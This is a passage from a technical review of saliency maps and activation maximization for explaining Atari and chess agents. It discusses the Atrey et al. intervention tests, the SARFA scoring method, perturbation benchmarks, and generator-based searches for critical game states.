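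Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this predictable opponent, and so barely needed to track the ball. Another possible explanation is that the agent's memory already held the ball's position and direction. Blurring the ball in one frame would then barely change the output, even if the agent depended on the ball completely.

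In one experiment, the researchers knew in advance what the saliency maps should show. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random hints. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly differed between the groups in all three games, because only the agents with useful hints were sensitive to those pixels.

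The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 11 judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 did. With the maps, 21 identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. The students also only had to notice a bright patch outside the playing area, which is easier than recognizing a strategy from patches that move inside it.

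### Forty-six claims and three experiments

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had been using saliency maps of game agents. Of 90 papers that cited one of four types of map, 11 used the maps as evidence about behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated a salient area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

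Two of those three cases came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorized positions. They placed an extra pellet next to a path their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, researchers suspected that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

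Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims, including the readings of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout above, and tested none of the eight with an experiment. The hint-pixel experiment tested whether the method could locate an important region in agents built for the test, so it does not support these claims about strategy.

Some claims in the survey were hard to test at all. One described a diver in the submarine game as "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims:

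> {objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. Researchers can test this by changing the bricks and checking whether the agent responds as expected.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

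Gradients, blurs and masks all act on a frame that the game has already drawn. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game's internal state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks or the current score. They did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that makes the state editable. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
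|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adversarial noise, and most saliency masks |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the bricks in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the player to a new position |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that changes more than the thing under study. Semantics-preserving changes are the most useful for testing a claim about strategy. For example, if an agent aims at tunnels, it should treat a tunnel on the left much like one on the right.

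They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Neither agent had recurrent memory, so the complication in the Pong example does not arise. For each game, they computed gradient maps, blur maps like those described above, and maps made by masking a whole object with the background colour.

### Moving the tunnel

In one frame of Breakout, the blur map was intense around a tunnel in the bricks. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern left to right and computed the map again, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The saliency pattern around the tunnel did not carry over in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways in steps, saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, and the result was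 still not symmetrical.

This contradicts the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel and responds to one wherever it appears. The original map may still have been accurate, because blurring the tunnel in that location did change the agent's outputs. The mistake was to infer from one location that the tunnel alone caused the change, when its location also mattered.

The test gives weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues measured how saliency changed, not whether the paddle moved to send the ball towards the tunnel's new position. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to aim only there. It would also have seen few tunnels elsewhere, so a mirrored board could be unlike those it trained on, even though the game drew it correctly.

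### Tampering with the score

In Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its place in a memorized route, since Amidar is deterministic and the same actions lead to the same scores. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
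- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The researchers followed 50 games under each change for 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward to differing degrees, typically because it died early, and the researchers singled out the irregular changes as harmful. Yet the saliency of the score display over time stayed very close to its pattern in normal play.

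They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object masking, from −0.10 to −0.02 for blurring, and from 0.261 to 0.286 for gradients, where they report only three of the four changes. The largest explains only about 8% of the variance. They describe all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but in their table only the one for the fixed score has a p-value above 0.05. The link is therefore weak but apparently not absent. Some of it may arise because they set saliency to zero once the agent died, which is also when its reward stopped growing.

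The drop in reward confirms one thing the map suggested, that the network uses the displayed score, since tampering with the score would do no harm if the network ignored it. But the result refutes the assumption that similar saliency means similar behaviour. The formula for blur saliency shows why. Suppose an agent scores two actions, left and right, and both scores are 0 when the display is blurred. A display of 120 gives scores of (2, 0), so the agent prefers left, and the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2^2 + 0^2) = 2$. A display of 0 gives scores of (0, 2), so the agent prefers right, and the saliency is again 2. The two maps are identical, even though the agent would turn in opposite directions.

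The experiment does not show how the agent uses the score. The agent may use it to tell where it is in a route, as the hypothesis suggested, or a score of 0 late in the game may disrupt the network because it has never seen a 0 at that point. The displayed score also rises with reward, which makes it a convenient cue for any network that has to predict reward.

### Moving the enemies

People watching the Amidar maps had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. If the impression was right, saliency should fall with distance, giving negative correlations:

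| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The paper gives a correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 under object masking in normal play. This must be a misprint, because a p-value of 0.35 over 1,000 frames corresponds to a correlation of about −0.03.

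Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance were not correlated even in normal play, so the impression of a link was an illusion. This fits the object-masking results, except for enemy 4, but not the blur maps, where nearer enemies were more salient in all five cases. The impression had some basis in the blur maps, and only the intervention showed that distance was probably not the cause. Distance and saliency may both depend on something else, such as where the player is in the maze.

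The intervention results are less precise than the observations. Judging from the p-values, the samples for enemies 2 to 5 were only about 110 to 150, so a weak effect could have been missed. Enemy 1 had a larger sample, and its blur correlation of −0.126 still has the expected sign (p = 0.01), but one such result among ten is not strong evidence. With gradient maps, every number under intervention was exactly zero, including the p-values, which suggests that saliency did not vary and the regression had no variation to fit.

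The experiment undermines one argument for the claim that the agent recognizes nearby enemies, but the claim could still be true. The experiment measured saliency and did not record whether the player moved away from enemies, so it does not show that the agent ignores them or fails to avoid them.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without other evidence. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier used their blur maps for this kind of exploration. Several of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed almost no saliency on the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that an agent caught by a ghost received zero reward rather than a penalty.

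In Pong, a saliency map can contain the relevant clue without making it obvious. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by looking at the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut using agents that choose actions from a readable list of objects and relations, such as the distance between two paddles. When they then hid the opponent from an ordinary neural-network agent whose saliency maps had looked sensible, the agent failed even to catch the ball.

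Hiding the opponent also creates a screen the agent has never seen, which might be enough to confuse it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a subtler change, made by overwriting the game's memory. The opponent plays normally until it returns the ball, then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The paddle stays visible, but the agent can no longer use its height to infer the ball's. This is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a collection covering over 33 games. Most of the variations make a game easier or leave it about as hard. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested did markedly worse on the variations than on the originals.

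In Pong, saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues argue that this misleads viewers into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant, as a person would. But the maps did show the opponent's paddle, and anyone who asked why an agent should need it could have arrived at the right experiment. Greydanus and colleagues had already suspected in 2018 that their Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent. They attributed this to a memorized series of actions, and the map alone could not have shown whether the agent was doing that or following the opponent's paddle.

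### Tracking saliency through training

Saliency maps remain popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them, most with experiments on Atari games, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. A newer approach takes measurements over many agents instead of inspecting single frames. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Beylier, Selder and colleagues add up the saliency on each object and track these totals throughout training.

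They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. The score of an object $o$, such as the ball, is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the share of the output that goes to unit $k$ in the last hidden layer, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the share of that unit that goes to pixel $p$. The set $S$ contains the units that together account for 90% of the output, and the average is over $N = 50$ labelled inputs.

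In Breakout, researchers compared four training algorithms, using ten agents per algorithm. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values from stored past transitions, while A2C and PPO learn a policy from recent play. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents, although all except DQN reached similar scores.

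Beylier and colleagues then tested this difference by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and part of the wall, which had received little saliency, and this affected none of the agents. This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the saliency predicted which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. Recolouring is what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, so it shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depend on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show what they use the bricks for.

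In a further experiment on the cause, the researchers retrained DQN agents with replay buffers holding between 100 and 1,000,000 transitions. With larger buffers, saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more vulnerable to recolouring. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

The researchers also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one, only the first ball affected the reward, and in another both did. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, even after they swapped the colours. The rewards alone would predict much of this preference. A more telling result is that agents in the first version still had some saliency on the worthless ball and sometimes hit it.

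Other inferences had weaker tests. The algorithms ended training with significantly different saliency totals in all four Atari games studied, but the recolouring test covered only Breakout. An object's saliency total also depends on its size. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share of the saliency before the agent had learned anything. This matters less when comparing algorithms in Breakout, because every agent saw the same bricks.

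The last case was a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. Its saliency was mostly on the sense of its own joints and muscles, not vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorized where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random and found more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009), although a repeat with gradient maps was inconclusive. The new agents also performed far worse, scoring an average of −4.5 compared with 76.4. This comparison shows that a different environment produces a different agent, but it does not test what the original agent relied on. A direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and check whether it still reached for the old positions.

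## Heat maps of action choice and of state value in four Atari games

An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter, and adding 5 to every score doesn't change its choice. An agent that learns action values also picks the action with the highest value, but the amount those values share reflects how much reward the agent expects from its current situation (the state value). Since an action value is the state value plus the action's advantage, a saliency map of it mixes regions that make the situation good or bad with regions that make one action better than another.

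### A score of 37.5 for a region that changes no decision

Suppose an agent has three actions worth 12, 10 and 10, and masking some region lowers each value by 5. The squared-change formula that Greydanus and colleagues used for their blur maps gives the region a score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2) = 37.5$$

The values are now 7, 5 and 5, so the agent still takes the first action by the same margin. The softmax turns values into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and it gives that action a probability of 0.79 both before and after. A map of action choice should therefore give this region a score of zero, while a map of state value should highlight it.

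Greydanus and colleagues designed the formula for agents that output action scores and a state value separately, and they drew a map for each output. The problem arises when researchers apply the formula to a network that outputs only action values. It also affects agents trained on equivalent rewards, because potential shaping lowers every optimal action value in a state by $\Phi(s)$. This can change a map of action values without changing the advantages or the optimal policy.

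Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that computes state value and action advantage in separate branches and adds them at the end. They drew gradient maps for each branch on two frames of the driving game Enduro. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little on an empty road but lit up when a car was immediately ahead, which is when steering matters.

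The split is not unique, because adding a constant to $V$ and subtracting it from every $A$ leaves $Q$ unchanged. Wang and colleagues fixed the constant by making the advantages average zero. The same idea gives an advantage for any network that outputs action values:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. In the example, the first action's advantage is 1.33 before and after masking. The strict definition would be useless here. If an agent always takes its best action, the state value equals the value of that action, and the advantage of the chosen action is always zero.

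### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a score for the choice alone. They call it SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $\tilde s$ the state after a change such as removing a chess piece. The first step measures how much the change lowers the softmax probability of $\hat a$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(\tilde s,\hat a)$$

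This is the specificity term. It is zero when all action values move together. The second step leaves out $\hat a$ and computes a softmax over the remaining actions, $P_{\text{rem}}$. It compares the results before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(\tilde s)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

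The relevance term $K$ falls below 1 when the change reorders the other actions. The saliency $S$ is the harmonic mean of the two terms, so it is low if either is low.

Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping a black rook and queen. Removing White's own queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so the queen should not count as important to this move. Removing the white knight that protects the bishop spoils this move in particular. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, so Puri and colleagues argue that the pawn is irrelevant to the move played.

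The three-action agent can represent all three cases. The table also includes object saliency from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), which removes an object and records the change in one action value.

| Values after the change (before: 12, 10, 10) | Squared change | Object saliency | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 5 (like the queen) | 37.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
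| 10, 10, 10 (like the knight) | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 12, 13, 10 (like the pawn) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

SARFA handles the first row as intended. In the third row, the relevance term lowers the score only from 0.69 to 0.59. The term has almost no effect when $\Delta p$ is small. For example, if $\Delta p$ is 0.02, halving $K$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers $S$ from 0.039 to 0.038.

It is also debatable whether the third region should have a low score. Without it, the agent would choose the second action, so the region is part of why the agent prefers the first. Someone asking why the engine did not play the other bishop move would want to see the pawn. The relevance term reflects a choice about which question to answer, and does not by itself make a map more faithful.

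The softmax makes SARFA scores depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best action unchanged but makes the probabilities much more extreme.

### Forty chess players

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps were useful by giving 15 chess puzzles, with an average rating of 1800, to 40 solid club players (Elo 1600 to 2000). Players saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

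| | No map | SARFA | Squared change | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with the other two kinds. The paper's text contradicts the last column, describing the object saliency maps as marginally better than none, and the improvements quoted in its introduction don't match the table either. The comparison between SARFA and no map doesn't depend on that column. If the answers were evenly divided, each condition had about 150, enough to make the gap of 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map unlikely to be chance.

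Puri and colleagues also asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Measured against the majority view, SARFA's scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, which means that about 92% of the time, a piece marked by most of the experts scored higher than one that wasn't.

Both results show that the maps highlight pieces that strong players consider important. In a puzzle with one correct move, such a map works as a hint. Stockfish is strong enough that its move choices probably depend on the same pieces, but a faithful map of a weak agent could be a very bad hint. Stockfish 10, the version used, also searched ahead and scored positions with hand-built rules rather than a neural network.

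Removing pieces can't show how important an empty square is, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge, even though chess moves often depend on open lines.

The white queen does belong on a map of state value. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato also removes pieces, but explains state value by using Shapley values to divide the engine's evaluation of the position among the pieces. A queen should normally receive a large share.

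### Five methods on four games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested faithfulness without human judges. They trained one DQN agent for each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played Space Invaders and Breakout very well and the other two badly. They compared five methods:

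| Method | Change to the screen | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a small square with one colour | Fall in the chosen action's value |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs a small circle | Squared change in all action values |
| RISE | Darkens random areas, many times over | Average value of the chosen action, weighted by how visible each pixel was |
| LIME | Blacks out random sets of superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels | Weight of each patch in a simple model fitted to the results |
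| SARFA | Blackens a small circle | The SARFA score |

The paper uses the name Noise Sensitivity for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. It includes three versions of LIME, which divide the screen into patches in different ways.

Anyone reimplementing SARFA should take the formula from Puri and colleagues, because the appendix to the preprint by Huber, Limmer and André (2021) sets $K$ equal to the divergence instead of $1/(1 + D_{KL})$. Under that definition, the knight-like region in the table above would score 0 and the pawn-like region 0.51, which reverses the ranking SARFA is meant to give. The journal version uses the reciprocal form but puts the two distributions in the opposite order. The error may be only in the write-up, not the code.

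Each method has settings, such as the size of the patch. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on sets of ten states and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. This is more systematic than the usual practice, which Beylier and colleagues describe as drawing maps for a few states and judging them by eye. Huber and colleagues then ran all the tests on 1,000 states from each game.

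### The flaw in Noise Sensitivity

The first test was the random-weights check, which randomizes the network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. Most methods depended on the weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods do when applied to image classifiers. LIME's maps kept their outlines, but Huber and colleagues attribute this to the edges of the superpixels, which are the same for a given screen whatever the network has learned.

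A more serious problem was that Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, although that layer determines which action has the highest value. To find the cause, they replaced the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. When they instead kept the blur but measured only the fall in the chosen action's value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, the maps depended much more on the output weights.

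They suggest that the original formula responds to a general change across all the outputs. A short calculation supports this. If masking a region changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and the output weights are $W$, the action values change by $W\Delta h$. When $W$ is random, the total size of $W\Delta h$ is roughly proportional to the size of $\Delta h$. The squared score then mostly measures how much masking the region changes the hidden layer, which is still intact at this stage of the test. The change in a single action value also depends on the direction of $\Delta h$, so it is much more sensitive to $W$.

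The repaired score uses only one action and keeps the sign of the change, and the test does not show how much each of these modifications contributed. The repair also does not separate action choice from state value. The region that lowers all three values by 5 gets a repaired score of 5, but a map of action choice should give it zero.

### Revealing the screen piece by piece

The second test, insertion, inserted 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. A larger area under the curve means a better ranking of the pixels. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps.

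They ran the test with two outputs. The first, a measure of state value, was the chosen action's value divided by its value on the real screen. The second was the advantage, computed with the averaging formula above. The first measure is not a pure test of state value, because the action value still contains the advantage. They tried both black and random noise as fills for the covered pixels, and used a random ranking of pixels as the baseline.

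| Test | Occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, action value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, advantage, noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
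| Frostbite, advantage, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With black fill, the best method differed between the two outputs. In Pac-Man, occlusion was best for the action value and SARFA for the advantage. SARFA's action-value score was not far above the random map's. SARFA also had the highest advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Breakout, by contrast, versions of LIME did best on most tests, but the results there also varied most from state to state.

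The displayed score in Pac-Man is an example of this split. The other methods often highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined did. They argue that the score indicates how well the game is going and that a player doesn't need it to choose a move. This is reasonable for Pac-Man, but an agent may still use information that a player doesn't need. In Amidar, tampering with the displayed score made the agent play worse.

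With noise as the fill, none of the carefully tuned methods in the first table beat random maps on the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The random maps led by 0.02 in each game, which means little because their scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2.

Some of the high scores are suspicious too. Each action-value curve ends at 1, the agent's value for the real screen, so an average of 3.08 implies that the agent valued some partly hidden screens far more than the real one. This is probably because occlusion keeps the sign of each effect. Hiding a dangerous ghost raises the action value, so the ghost gets a negative score and appears last, and for most of the test the agent sees pellets without ghosts. A map can therefore score very well by ranking one of the most important objects last, much as signed attributions did on the older deletion tests for time series.

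### Why the test favours maps made with the same fill

Huber and colleagues knew from their tuning that the colour used to make a map affected its score. They repeated the insertion tests with grey squares for occlusion and with blurred circles for SARFA, leaving the other settings alone. In Pac-Man, the results reversed:

| Output and map | Black test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|
| Action value: occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
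| Action value: occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Action value: random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Advantage: SARFA with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Advantage: SARFA with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Advantage: random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Frostbite showed the same reversal for occlusion. Black squares scored 5.65 on the black test and 0.56 on the noise test, while grey squares scored 0.50 and 3.54.

The black occlusion map and the black insertion test give similar results about which pixels matter because both remove information by making pixels black. For example, if the background is black, covering an empty corridor with black changes nothing, so the map gives the corridor a score of zero and ranks visible objects such as pellets first. The test starts with a black screen, so uncovering the corridor also changes nothing.

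The network can treat a grey square in an empty corridor as an object, so grey occlusion can give the corridor a high score. On the black test, uncovering the corridor first wastes steps, which would explain why grey occlusion did worse than a random map. On the noise test, the corridor starts out full of random specks, and uncovering it shows that it is empty. The noise also averages out to mid-grey, so grey squares are closer to the noise than black squares are. Blurring spreads bright objects into the dark pixels around them, which may be why blurred maps also did better on the noise test. The blurred maps still depended on the fill.

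Both kinds of map may therefore be accurate. Maps made with black show which visible objects matter, and maps made with grey also show where an extra object would matter. Black fill is the more natural choice in games with dark backgrounds, since removing an object usually leaves a screen that resembles the game. The agent has never seen a screen of noise, so poor results on the noise test are weaker evidence about normal play. But the black test isn't a fair comparison between a method that uses black and one that uses blur.

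For image classifiers, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared zeros with random noise to show the off-distribution problem in deletion tests.

SARFA does not always outperform general-purpose methods. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared their own method, VisionMask, with others in six environments, including Ms. Pac-Man. VisionMask trains a second network to highlight, for each action, the pixels that lead the agent to choose it over the alternatives. They measured the probability of the chosen action, which should leave out the state value much as the advantage does. In Ms. Pac-Man, the insertion scores, where higher is better, were 15.6 for SARFA, 14.2 for the blur method, 45.7 for RISE and 62.8 for VisionMask. On deletion, where lower is better, SARFA beat RISE, 18.8 to 26.2.

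Their Ms. Pac-Man agent used PPO, which has no action values. This may have put SARFA at a disadvantage, because Puri and colleagues designed it for action values. The fill mattered again. When Zuo and colleagues varied the fill for VisionMask in Super Mario Bros, the background colour gave the best insertion score, 67.5 against 51.7 for black, while black gave the best deletion score, 16.8 against 20.4. RISE came first on their test of whether maps stay stable under small changes to the screen, which they attribute to the test using the same type of perturbation as RISE.

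## Inputs synthesized to excite game agents and time-series classifiers

Unlike a saliency map, which explains an output on an existing input, activation maximization builds a new input, so it could reveal situations that never arose while anyone was watching the agent. The search has to stay among inputs that the game could produce, which is difficult. Many Atari agents see the last four frames at once, each 84 by 84 grey pixels, so the search adjusts 28,224 numbers, while the console stores the whole state of a game in only 1,024 bits. Nearly every setting of the pixels therefore matches no state of the game, and the four frames must also fit together as successive moments.

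### Starting from noise

In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games and connected them to Lucid, a library for visualizing image networks. They searched for inputs that excite the agents, starting from four frames of random noise and shifting the frames by a few pixels between steps. For some images, they also penalized differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) and pushed unneeded pixels towards zero.

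Such and colleagues show results for DQN and for Rainbow, a more elaborate version of it. Images synthesized for units in the first layer showed edge-like patterns. In Freeway, one of three Rainbow units seemed to pick out the lanes of the road. The Pong images contained vertical lines and small blobs that might be paddles and balls, though Such and colleagues warn that these resemblances need further checks. In the submarine game Seaquest, the image for one of Rainbow's outputs suggested a submarine and the seabed, but the images for DQN's outputs were not interpretable.

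That last contrast is weak evidence of which agent learned better features, because the two searches had different targets. A DQN output is the value of an action, while the Rainbow output was the probability of a low future reward.

Such and colleagues settled some of these interpretations by finding the patches of real frames that activated each unit most. One Rainbow unit's synthesized image contained objects that blink between frames, and the real patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine blinked just before running out of oxygen. Another unit's synthesized image was unclear, but its patches showed the submarine nearing the surface. The synthesized images alone would not have supported either conclusion. Such and colleagues had also tuned some penalties by hand to improve the images, which favours images that look like the game whether or not they explain the unit.

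Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried more of the usual remedies on a DQN agent, including blurring, rotation, rescaling and cropping. The searches still produced images that excited the agent but were far from any valid game state. Rupprecht et al. suggest that the agent's features are too simple to rebuild a frame. The remedies may also contribute, since smoothing suits photographs but erases details such as the ball in Pong. Activation maximization later also failed on an agent for the platform game CoinRun.

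The search can work without such help when the input is small. *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the search to an agent that balances a pole on a cart and observes a few named quantities. Each quantity started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maximizing the probability of pushing forward moved the pole's angle to 1, and maximizing the probability of pushing backward moved it close to 0, while the other quantities barely changed. The search is also easier for text reward models, because researchers can try every token in a fixed vocabulary.

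### A generator trained on the agent's frames

Rupprecht and colleagues' remedy was to search among the outputs of a second network that had learned to draw game frames. They let the agent play, with one action in ten chosen at random, and collected 10,000 frames. On these they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a frame $s$ into a distribution over 100 numbers, called the latent space, and its decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into a frame $\hat s$. Training took about four hours on one graphics card and minimized

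$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_p + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

with $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The terms do the following:

- $\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_i w_i(\hat s_i - s_i)^2$ is the reconstruction error, with a weight $w_i$ for each pixel. The weights are a saliency map of the agent's policy, made with Guided BackProp and scaled to sum to 1, so errors on salient objects cost more.
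- $\mathcal{L}_a = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat s)\rVert_2^2$ compares the agent's outputs, such as its action values, on the real frame and on the reconstruction.
- $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution gives a reasonable starting frame.

The search then leaves both networks fixed and changes only the latent description $x$. If $g(x)$ is the frame decoded from it, gradient descent minimizes

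$$E(x) = T\big(A(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

where $T$ is the target and $R$ penalizes descriptions far from the standard normal distribution.

### Targets for good, bad and critical states

The targets use a soft maximum of the action values $q_1, \dots, q_m$, which is an average that gives higher values far more weight:

$$\text{softmax-value}(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

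A soft minimum does the reverse. With action values of 12, 10 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the soft maximum is 11.76 and the soft minimum is 2.00.

| State sought | What the search does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Minimizes the soft maximum, so even the best action is poor | Seaquest just before the agent loses |
| High value | Maximizes the soft minimum, so even the worst action is good | States with high reward whatever the agent does |
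| Critical | Maximizes the gap between the two | Enemies on both sides in Kung Fu Master |
| Suited to one action | Maximizes that action's value | An enemy that the agent avoids by moving left |

The search minimizes $E$, but the printed targets for high-value and critical states are quantities to maximize, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the signs. Minimizing the targets as printed would lead to states where some action is terrible and to states where the choice of action makes no difference.

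The critical-state target depends only on the advantages, because a change in state value shifts the soft maximum and the soft minimum equally. State value does affect a search for a high value of "left", so that search may mostly find states that are good for any action.

### Playing through the generator

To check what the generator preserved, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play while seeing only reconstructed frames. If the reconstructions keep everything the agent needs, its score should not fall. The table gives averages over 20 games:

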